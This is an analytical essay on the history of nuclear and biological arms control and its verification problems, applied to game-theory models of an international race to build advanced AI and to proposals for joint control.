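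The Soviet position shifted. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables from Stalin's files. He recounts that a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, complained in October 1946 that his side seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By June 1947 the Soviet Union was proposing that inspectors visit mines and plants periodically, weigh and analyse the material, and make special visits if they suspected a violation. But the plants would stay in national hands, and the Security Council, where the veto applied, would decide any punishment. Most of the commission's members thought this inadequate. It was close to the arrangement that Lilienthal's board had rejected a year earlier.

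### Who moves first

The two governments also disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first, and either order would have left one side exposed. Baruch wanted a working system of control in place before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had, whereas Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed first.

Under the American timetable, the authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, so its geologists would have located Soviet mines while the United States still had bombs to attack them with. Under the Soviet timetable, the United States would have given up its main military advantage before anyone could check whether a Soviet programme existed. Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, pointed out that America had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should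 not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

Acheson's committee had hoped to solve this by moving in stages. The United States would first disclose only what other governments needed to understand the plan, which the committee estimated might save a capable rival up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. Most of the remaining science would follow when the authority was set up, then industrial know-how, and finally the details of bomb construction. If the plan collapsed before the last stage, the United States would still be ahead. This helped make the plan acceptable in Washington but gave Moscow a reason to distrust it. According to Wu, the consultants added a section on stages reluctantly, because they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan.

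American negotiators never said when the United States would reach the last stage and give up its bombs. They promised only that it would do so once the safeguards in operation gave security to every state taking part, and the United States would have had a large say in deciding when that was. In 1947 the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The Soviet side wanted to destroy the weapons, while the Americans worried more about the nuclear fuel inside them, which could be reused in new ones.

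On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan, though talks continued until November 1949, two months after Truman announced the first Soviet test.

### Why it failed

One explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give it up either. Holloway reads the cables as showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully, but not that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

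Soviet writers blamed the American terms, which they said would have put Soviet production under American control and let the United States collect military intelligence. This was propaganda, but the fear had some basis, because the proposed authority would have needed to know where every Soviet mine and plant was, and 10 of the commission's 12 members had voted with the United States. Wu also faults the American side for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

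Stalin's determination to build a bomb seems the strongest explanation for the plan's failure, since it would probably have defeated gentler terms as well. But the order of steps still mattered, because even a Soviet leader willing to live without a bomb would have had good reason to refuse a plan that opened his country years before the Americans disarmed. Because the Soviets refused, Truman never had to set a date for American disarmament, and his willingness to go through with it was never tested.

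Sharing broke down even between allies. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed that their countries would collaborate fully after the war. In April 1946 Truman told the British that this covered only basic science, not help with building plants. One reason was that a secret agreement with Britain would have been awkward while the United States was publicly promoting international control. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which outlawed the kind of sharing the British expected. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

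### The later bargain: technology for safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is based on a more modest exchange than the 1946 plan. States receive help with civilian nuclear technology and accept safeguards, which are accounts and inspections used to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this exchange part of a wider bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The bargain avoided the dispute of 1946 because it did not require the nuclear powers to give up anything first.

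In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) call the Non-Proliferation Treaty arguably very successful, since about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so. They think civilian help was an important factor in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that alliances mattered too, and that some critics believe the help spread weapons technology. The critics' best example is India, which in 1974 tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

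Lilienthal's board was therefore partly right to doubt that inspecting national plants would work. Inspection failed against some determined states, but most countries had less reason to cheat than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946. The treaty is mainly a bargain between countries with the bomb and countries without it, so its record is weaker evidence of what two leading rivals would accept from each other.

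Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to ask whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race. A leader and a laggard both do research, the first to reach a major milestone gains a large advantage, and some discoveries harm both sides. The leader can offer to share certain results if the laggard gives up the most dangerous work. In the model, this offer can succeed where cash payments fail. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out, the laggard would eventually fall too far behind to threaten a return to the race, and the leader would stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. This condition is hard to meet when each side hides its progress, as American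 and Soviet scientists did in 1946.

### What carries over to AI

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because few factories can make them and large projects need them. States could copy the rule about mines by treating any very large training project outside a joint programme as a violation, whatever its purpose, so that inspectors would not have to judge motives. The argument that a controlling agency must do its own research also applies to AI, since inspectors who have never built such systems may not recognise a dangerous new method.

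The comparison with uranium is limited. Private companies already own huge numbers of chips, and building a data centre is ordinary business, unlike opening an unauthorised uranium mine, so any limit would have to depend on size. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute, whereas the consultants did not expect any discovery to make uranium unnecessary. If AI needs fewer and fewer chips, controlling it will become more like controlling common materials such as clay and iron, which the consultants were glad not to face.

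The largest difference is that people can copy model weights, unlike reactors. This would help preserve a balance, because every partner could hold the same weights and keep them if another left. But it would also remove most of the warning time. A state that seized a reactor would still have needed months to make a bomb, whereas a state that copied the weights would already have a working system. It could then improve that system in secret, although it would still need many chips to run it at scale. There is also no dependable way to denature a model, because developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

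Because AI models can be copied, it is also harder to decide who moves first. In 1946 the United States could explain the theory and keep its plants and bombs, so if negotiations failed it might have lost a year of its lead. If an AI leader handed over its weights at the start, it would permanently lose its whole advantage in that model. A plan for a joint laboratory would have to delay that step or avoid it, perhaps by letting partners use a model without being able to copy it. Bohr's first step would be easier to repeat with AI, because governments can discuss what they would do about superintelligence without revealing how to build it.

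## The hidden Soviet biological weapons programme and the cost of inspection

The negotiators of 1946 never found out whether a great power would keep a ban that nobody could check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was such a ban. It outlawed a whole class of weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it for at least 17 years.

### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stockpiles over the next three years. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, although diplomats had until then always negotiated on biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet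 Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a submission to Congress, the two governments removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The convention, signed on 10 April 1972, banned states from developing, making, keeping or transferring biological weapons, but it left research legal and provided for no inspections.

Both governments had long been wary of inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites a 1951 CIA report which warned that more thorough inspections would let the Soviets hide less but would also expose more American secrets. The report recommended limiting inspections, even though the CIA saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal likewise acknowledged that inspections were necessary but would reveal information harmful to security.

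At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The programme dated from 1928, and the new money was for applying molecular genetics to it.

### Behind civilian cover

Much of the expanded programme belonged to Biopreparat, founded in 1973. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes it as a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as a cover for weapons work, with about forty sites, a dozen of them major complexes. Roughly half the staff developed weapons and the rest worked on cures and antidotes, so a visitor could have seen plenty of real medical work. Leitenberg puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 sites, including parts of the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and a test range on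 an island in the Aral Sea. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), a report on Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history.

At least seven or eight of the plants stood ready for a major war and together could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. It is hard to tell from such a plant's appearance that it is meant for weapons, because it need not contain any in peacetime. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems. Its scientists had also bred drug-resistant anthrax, although the stockpiles still held only older strains without genetic modification.

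The Bangor Daily News describes a plan to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with waves of plague. Leitenberg found no evidence of a missile warhead for biological agents, and the bombers that carried the weapons could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. He concludes that the targets must have been in Europe and China.

An accident nearly exposed the programme in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and drifted over a residential area, killing at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the plant, so they could not disprove this explanation.

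The American and British governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from defectors. In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major weapons laboratory, fled to Britain. In March 1990 the two governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme, and over the next 16 months they raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew the programme existed, but he repeatedly denied it. His military officials habitually lied to him too, so he may not have known its full extent.

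Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it. The encyclopaedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* dates his decree to 11 April 1992 and quotes a later judgement that officials did not obey it. The men who had advised him to continue the programme kept their posts. More defectors then reported that work was continuing, and in September 1992 the United States and Britain pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement, which promised access to the Russian defence ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators dragged out talks on how to carry out the visits until all three governments gave up in 1996.

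Foreigners got into the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites because the United States and the European Union were paying to convert them to civilian work, and they could satisfy themselves that those sites had changed. A signed statement and a friendly president had not been enough to get them into the defence ministry's three main laboratories, which were still closed when Leitenberg gave his evidence in 2014.

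### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

American officials had given Moscow a reason to think the United States was still developing biological weapons. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. About six months later, the Central Committee approved the expansion of the Soviet programme.

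Accounts differ on how much the deception mattered. Raymond Garthoff asked in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception may have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax work. According to the Bangor Daily News, they believe Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were making one. Two years after the history appeared, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He relied on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists. He also noted that the Central Committee papers he had seen never mention the deception, and that Soviet intelligence never found any site of the supposed American work.

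The papers are weak evidence, since the earliest date from 1986, 15 years after the decision. Failing to find a site need not have reassured Soviet officers, who could have reasoned as the US Air Force had when it treated missing Soviet missile bases as proof of good concealment. Public Soviet accusations don't show what officials believed, because Moscow had been inventing stories of American germ warfare since 1949. The interviews are the best evidence available, and they suggest that the Soviet Union would have cheated anyway. The deception may still have made the anthrax programme larger. The deception could work only because the United States had really stopped but had no accepted way to prove it.

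### Enough to assure, too little to endanger

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree not to arm, even though two that both arm often end up poorer and no safer than if neither had. They argue that the cause is the transparency–security trade-off: states refuse inspections because what inspectors see could also help the rival attack. Otherwise, a state could let its rival inspect to remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why agreements are rare.

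In their model, one state may build a new weapon and the other watches. In each period the watching state either offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as a strike or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try for the weapon. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present. A successful attempt becomes known at once. An agreement can deter secret cheating if

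δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for good behaviour, *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if punished for cheating, and δ is a discount for having to wait one period. The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the discount, that the reward is worth 20, the weapon is worth 60, and an attempt costs 1 and has a one in ten chance of success. The expected gain from cheating is then 5, so the chance of losing the reward must be at least 25 per cent. Success reveals itself, which accounts for 10 percentage points, so the watching state must detect about 17 per cent of failed attempts to make up the rest. If the weapon is worth 110 instead, the watching state must detect about 44 per cent. A state whose spies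 and satellites detect 20 per cent of failed attempts could therefore make the first agreement without inspectors, but not the second.

Inspectors can detect more cheating, but what they learn also makes an attack by the watching state more likely to succeed. Beyond a certain level of openness, the watching state could gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, or the inspected state could gain more by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. An agreement is possible only if cheating can be deterred with less openness than this. For example, if inspectors must catch 44 per cent of attempts to deter cheating, but the limit on openness lets them catch only 30 per cent, the two states will arm.

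If inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other state would see cheating as soon as it began and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by trying one.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. He had good reason to fear that inspections would endanger him, because the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American leaders took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

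Better-designed inspections can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the design of the others.

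The Soviet biological programme fits this account only in part. Foreign intelligence could not detect cheating reliably, and the defence ministry's laboratories probably held secrets that any army would protect. But the Soviet Union was also cheating, which is enough to explain why it kept inspectors out. A rival can infer very little from a refusal alone, since Iraq refused when it had no active programme and the Soviet Union refused when it had an enormous one. The model also assumes that a finished weapon becomes known and improves its owner's bargaining position. The Soviet Union hid its finished weapons and so gained no such advantage, which suggests that it wanted them for use in war.

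### Which technologies can be inspected

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), rate weapons technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the two kinds of equipment look different, come from different production lines, are kept in different places and take a long time to convert. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it is high for cheap technologies with many uses. Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they learn more about other things in the process if integration is high.

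| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects. Long-range rockets since 1970: treaties that satellites could largely monitor | Close inspection needed, but tolerable. Nuclear technology: inspectors in civilian plants |
| **High integration** | Inspection risky, but seldom needed. Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which each navy checked through its own intelligence | "Dead zone". Space technology since 1970: three failed rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons |

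Arms control can become easier or harder as a technology changes. Talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed partly because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans insisted on inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood in the open, and the Americans dropped the demand. Anti-satellite weapons, however, became harder to control. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to wreck it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

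Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953, when the revolution in molecular biology began. Governments could agree on the Geneva Protocol of 1925 because it banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which everyone can see. Biotechnology is the only one of the five technologies in the dead zone with an arms control treaty, but that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, has no verification. Attempts to add it have failed. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, report that in 2001 the United States rejected both a draft protocol to strengthen the convention and the format of the negotiations. Washington objected that the protocol would put defence and business secrets at risk.

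Chemical weapons do not fit the grid well. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology the same as modern biotechnology, as hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces and very widely used in civilian industry. Yet they place it in the cell with nuclear technology, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection system. Chemical companies pressed for limits that would protect their trade secrets, and the negotiators found terms the companies could accept. The two properties therefore cannot explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Inspecting a technology used throughout civilian industry is difficult but sometimes possible.

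### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe concluded in 2023 that international control of military AI would face insurmountable obstacles, and they developed the argument in their September 2025 chapter of Kreps and colleagues. Because the same system can often be used for civilian or military purposes, inspectors would need to examine algorithms, training data and how a state uses its systems, which would expose both military weaknesses and commercial secrets. They therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI inspectors might learn about almost everything, unlike nuclear inspectors, who learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft from visiting a power station. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI.

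Their historical data are weaker evidence about AI than about drones or satellites. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. Their chapter describes AI as a technology of this kind. If AI mainly improves existing weapons, it falls outside the cases they studied. But if AI could become a decisive weapon in its own right, rivals would have much more reason to limit it than they had to limit electricity.

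Katzke and Futerman use the two properties from the 2023 article and agree that controls on AI in general would probably fail, but they make an exception for superintelligence. They think a project to build it would be distinguishable from most civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. And until someone builds superintelligence, no economy or army can depend on it, so inspections would reveal fewer unrelated secrets. States could protect more of those secrets by keeping the project's chips away from those that run military AI. Because the danger is so great, Katzke and Futerman expect governments to tolerate some loss of secrets. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less compute.

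The way people use frontier models in 2026 supports only part of this argument. The largest training projects still stand out by their size, but their purpose doesn't set them apart, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell the most advanced models to businesses, scientists, programmers and governments. Each new model is both a commercial product and a step towards a more powerful one, and the companies use their current models to help develop the next. An inspector looking for a superintelligence project at such a company would see the core of its business. The companies' work is also directly linked to national security. Kreps and colleagues note that Anthropic announced as early as November 2024 that it had installed Claude in a Top Secret environment to help the agency in charge of American nuclear warheads evaluate risks.

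The systems from which superintelligence would grow are already part of the economy, though superintelligence itself may not be yet. Separating the chips would protect some military secrets, but not the algorithms that make one company's model better than another's, and those algorithms are what a rival would most like to copy.

A limit on the size of every training project, modelled on the 1946 plan's rule about uranium mines, would again make superintelligence distinguishable from ordinary AI, as Katzke and Futerman's argument requires. Inspectors could largely check compliance without reading any code. But the limit would also stop companies from training the commercial models their customers expect next. Because AI is so widely used, an agreement would then be costly even if inspection revealed no secrets. Katzke and Futerman can answer that avoiding a war or a loss of control is worth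 that sacrifice. This is a strong answer if governments share their view of the danger, but the case for control then rests more on fear of superintelligence than on the ability to distinguish it from ordinary AI.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting use instead of possession, as the Geneva Protocol did. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. This may be acceptable for an AI-guided drone, since the victim would survive to retaliate. A restriction on use would offer little protection against a system that gave its owner a decisive military advantage the first time it was used.

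## What models and war games say about knowing a rival's progress

In the nuclear and biological cases, secrecy led governments into serious errors, but openness was also dangerous when it showed that one side was weak. There are too few cases to tell which effect is stronger. Game theorists have therefore built models that vary what each rival knows while holding everything else fixed. Their results differ, mainly because they assume different things about how easily a small lead turns into victory and how much each side minds losing.

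### How openness can make a race more reckless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

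A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is just as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions, but when µ is large, capability usually decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate what teams would do if none knew anyone's capability, if each knew only its own, and if each knew everyone's. The second condition resembles secret parallel programmes and the third resembles open ones. The table applies their formulas to two teams, where *x* is the winner's own capability and Δ is its lead over the other team.

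| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk if *e* = 1, µ = 1 | Risk if *e* = 1, µ = 4 | Risk if *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | Risk if *e* = 0.5, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / 2*e* | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | *x* / (1 + *e*) | 67% | 8% | 56% | 5% |
| Both capabilities | Δ / *e* | 67% | 23% | 42% | 12% |

Openness more than doubles the average risk of disaster when µ is 4, but lowers it when both µ and enmity are small. To see why, suppose that enmity is 1 and µ is 4, and that a team with a capability of 3 knows nothing about its rival. It is probably ahead, so it takes complete precautions. Then it learns that the rival has a capability of 2.9. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win the race by choosing one just under 0.4. The rival would then have an almost 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, which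 it prefers to letting the leader win. So the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1, where the rival could overtake it only by giving up all of its own precautions. The leader then wins with a 90 per cent risk of disaster. If the rival's capability were 2.2, the risk would be 20 per cent.

Openness lowers the risk taken by a weak leader whose rival is much weaker. A team with a capability of 0.9 that does not know its rival's capability has good reason to think it is behind, and it runs a 55 per cent risk. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.1, it runs a 20 per cent risk. The danger under secrecy therefore comes from races between two weak teams, while under openness it comes from close races. As µ grows, races between two weak teams become unusual sooner than close races do, so secrecy becomes safer than openness.

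Complete ignorance is safest. With µ at 4 and enmity at 1, a team that knows nobody's capability and lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a percentage point of risk without any benefit. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Leading developers in 2026 have a much better idea of what they can build, so the useful comparison is now between the second and third conditions.

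The same formulas support joint development. With enmity at 1 and µ at 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8 to 33 per cent under secrecy and from 23 to 45 per cent under openness. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors. They also suggest that shared discoveries and joint projects could reduce enmity, which lowers the risk in every condition. They advise teams to keep their private knowledge secret when enmity is high, but concede in a footnote that this can make it harder to build trust.

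This case for secrecy generously assumes that a team that cannot see its rival still knows the true range of capabilities the rival might have, so secrecy makes it uncertain but never mistaken. The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb and the officials who believed in the missile gap had no such knowledge. Albert Einstein said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." The model leaves out errors of this kind, which were the main harm caused by secrecy between 1939 and 1961.

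### When a small lead is not enough to win

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, about 65 per cent if *m* is 6, and more than 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

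A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise the chance of winning. Decisiveness (*m*) also affects whether openness helps. States that can see each other's progress may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut their precautions to win. The second effect can outweigh the first when *m* is high, but not when it is low. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy only when *m* is below about 6. In an infinitely decisive race with the same values, the risk under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues is about 49 per cent with or without openness, so openness does not always add much risk.

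Where AI falls on this scale is a matter of judgement. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. By that test, the AI race has probably become more decisive, since developers can make better models largely by adding compute, although a new algorithm could still change who leads. They also think states that expect rapid progress are likely to believe the race is decisive. If so, openness would be most likely to cause recklessness when superintelligence seems close, which is also when governments would most want to know how far their rivals had got.

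The atomic bomb shows how such beliefs can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one. Edward Teller and some colleagues had calculated that the explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere but still worried that it might, and the United States went ahead with the first test anyway.

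Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four other cases to support their claims about openness. They think a visible wide gap kept most countries from racing for nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while a hidden one drove the missile race of the 1950s. The launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they put a satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built its bombs in secret and set off no race with its rivals. These cases are better evidence about effort than about safety. A failed satellite launch is not a global disaster, and the missile race was mostly a contest over numbers of weapons, which Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish from a race to invent a dangerous technology. South Africa is a weak test of secrecy between near-equals, because it was the two superpowers that objected to its programme.

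Whether a wide gap between rivals reduces risk depends on their enmity. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technologies, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a related 2021 model by Stafford and colleagues, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

*Pause from behind losing heroically*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that a laggard that cannot win whatever it does might as well stop and lose with less danger of an AI takeover. It adds that under some conditions the leader should then stop too, until the laggard starts again or the danger has fallen as far as seems possible. This requires a laggard that can see that it cannot win and prefers a rival's victory to an AI takeover. A government that considers the two equally bad has nothing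 to gain from pausing.

In the models so far, only the winner's precautions affect safety. If both sides run dangerous tests along the way, each relies partly on the other's care and takes less of its own. In the simplest version that Emery-Xu and colleagues examine, neither side knows its own capability. With an enmity of 0.9 and equal responsibility for safety, each side's precautions then fall to 55 per cent of their former level, unless they were already at the maximum. A race in which both sides can do harm seems closer to AI development than one in which only the winner can, because the loser's experiments could also go out of control.

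### The suicide region

An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where each knows that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but fears the other winning more. The idea comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which uses a mathematical model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI. In the model, the winner takes nearly the whole prize, but a catastrophe would hit both players.

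In a simplified version of the model with invented numbers, the first side to deploy gains a prize worth 50, and deployment by either side carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. Each side's expected loss from catastrophe is then 100, so the side that deploys first can expect −50 and the other side −100. Deploying first brings an expected loss, but a smaller one than letting the rival deploy. If each side would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe instead, the two figures become −150 and −200, and the advantage of going first is still 50, because each side faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whoever deploys. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore concludes that a greater danger does not deter the race, and even widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

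With these numbers, however, both sides would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get 0. A government that was sure its rival would wait should wait too. But waiting may not last. In models of this kind the technology becomes more valuable over time, so each side expects the other to deploy eventually and has a reason to deploy just before it does. The other side can reason in the same way, which brings the date forward until both can expect to lose by deploying. Seeing that a rival has not deployed today does little to stop this, because the rival could still deploy tomorrow.

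*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes a "windfall clause", under which the winner would promise to share its gains. In the invented example, sharing half the prize gives both sides a payoff of −75 whichever one deploys, so neither has a reason to rush. Another remedy is to make private developers liable for the harm they might cause. Both remedies look more practical for companies than for rival states, because a state with a decisive military advantage could refuse to pay and nobody could force it to. Joint development would partly avoid this problem if the partners shared the technology before anyone won.

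### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The value of monitoring a rival also depends on what a government would do if it knew the rival was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race anyway. RAND, an American research organisation whose staff developed this thought experiment in the 1950s, describes two captured partners in crime who must each choose between betraying the other and staying silent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain how advocates of racing apply this logic to AI, though the paper rejects the argument. In this version of the game, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and a mutual race is worth 2. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so knowing the rival's choice would not change its decision.

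RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also starts from a prisoner's dilemma. In this model the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is unusual, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Only the final version of the model includes existential risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

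Including such a risk can turn the race into a different game. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose, with the advocates' payoffs, that any race carries a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −20 to both sides. The payoff from racing alone then falls from 4 to 2.8, below the 3 that a state gets from mutual restraint. If the rival races, though, racing is still better than holding back.

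Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Other writers call it a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) apply the story to the United States and China, and warn that a breakdown in communication could make each overestimate the other's threat and set off an escalating spiral. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise call mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for each state. A RAND report on the race to AGI takes no side and presents the choice as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks.

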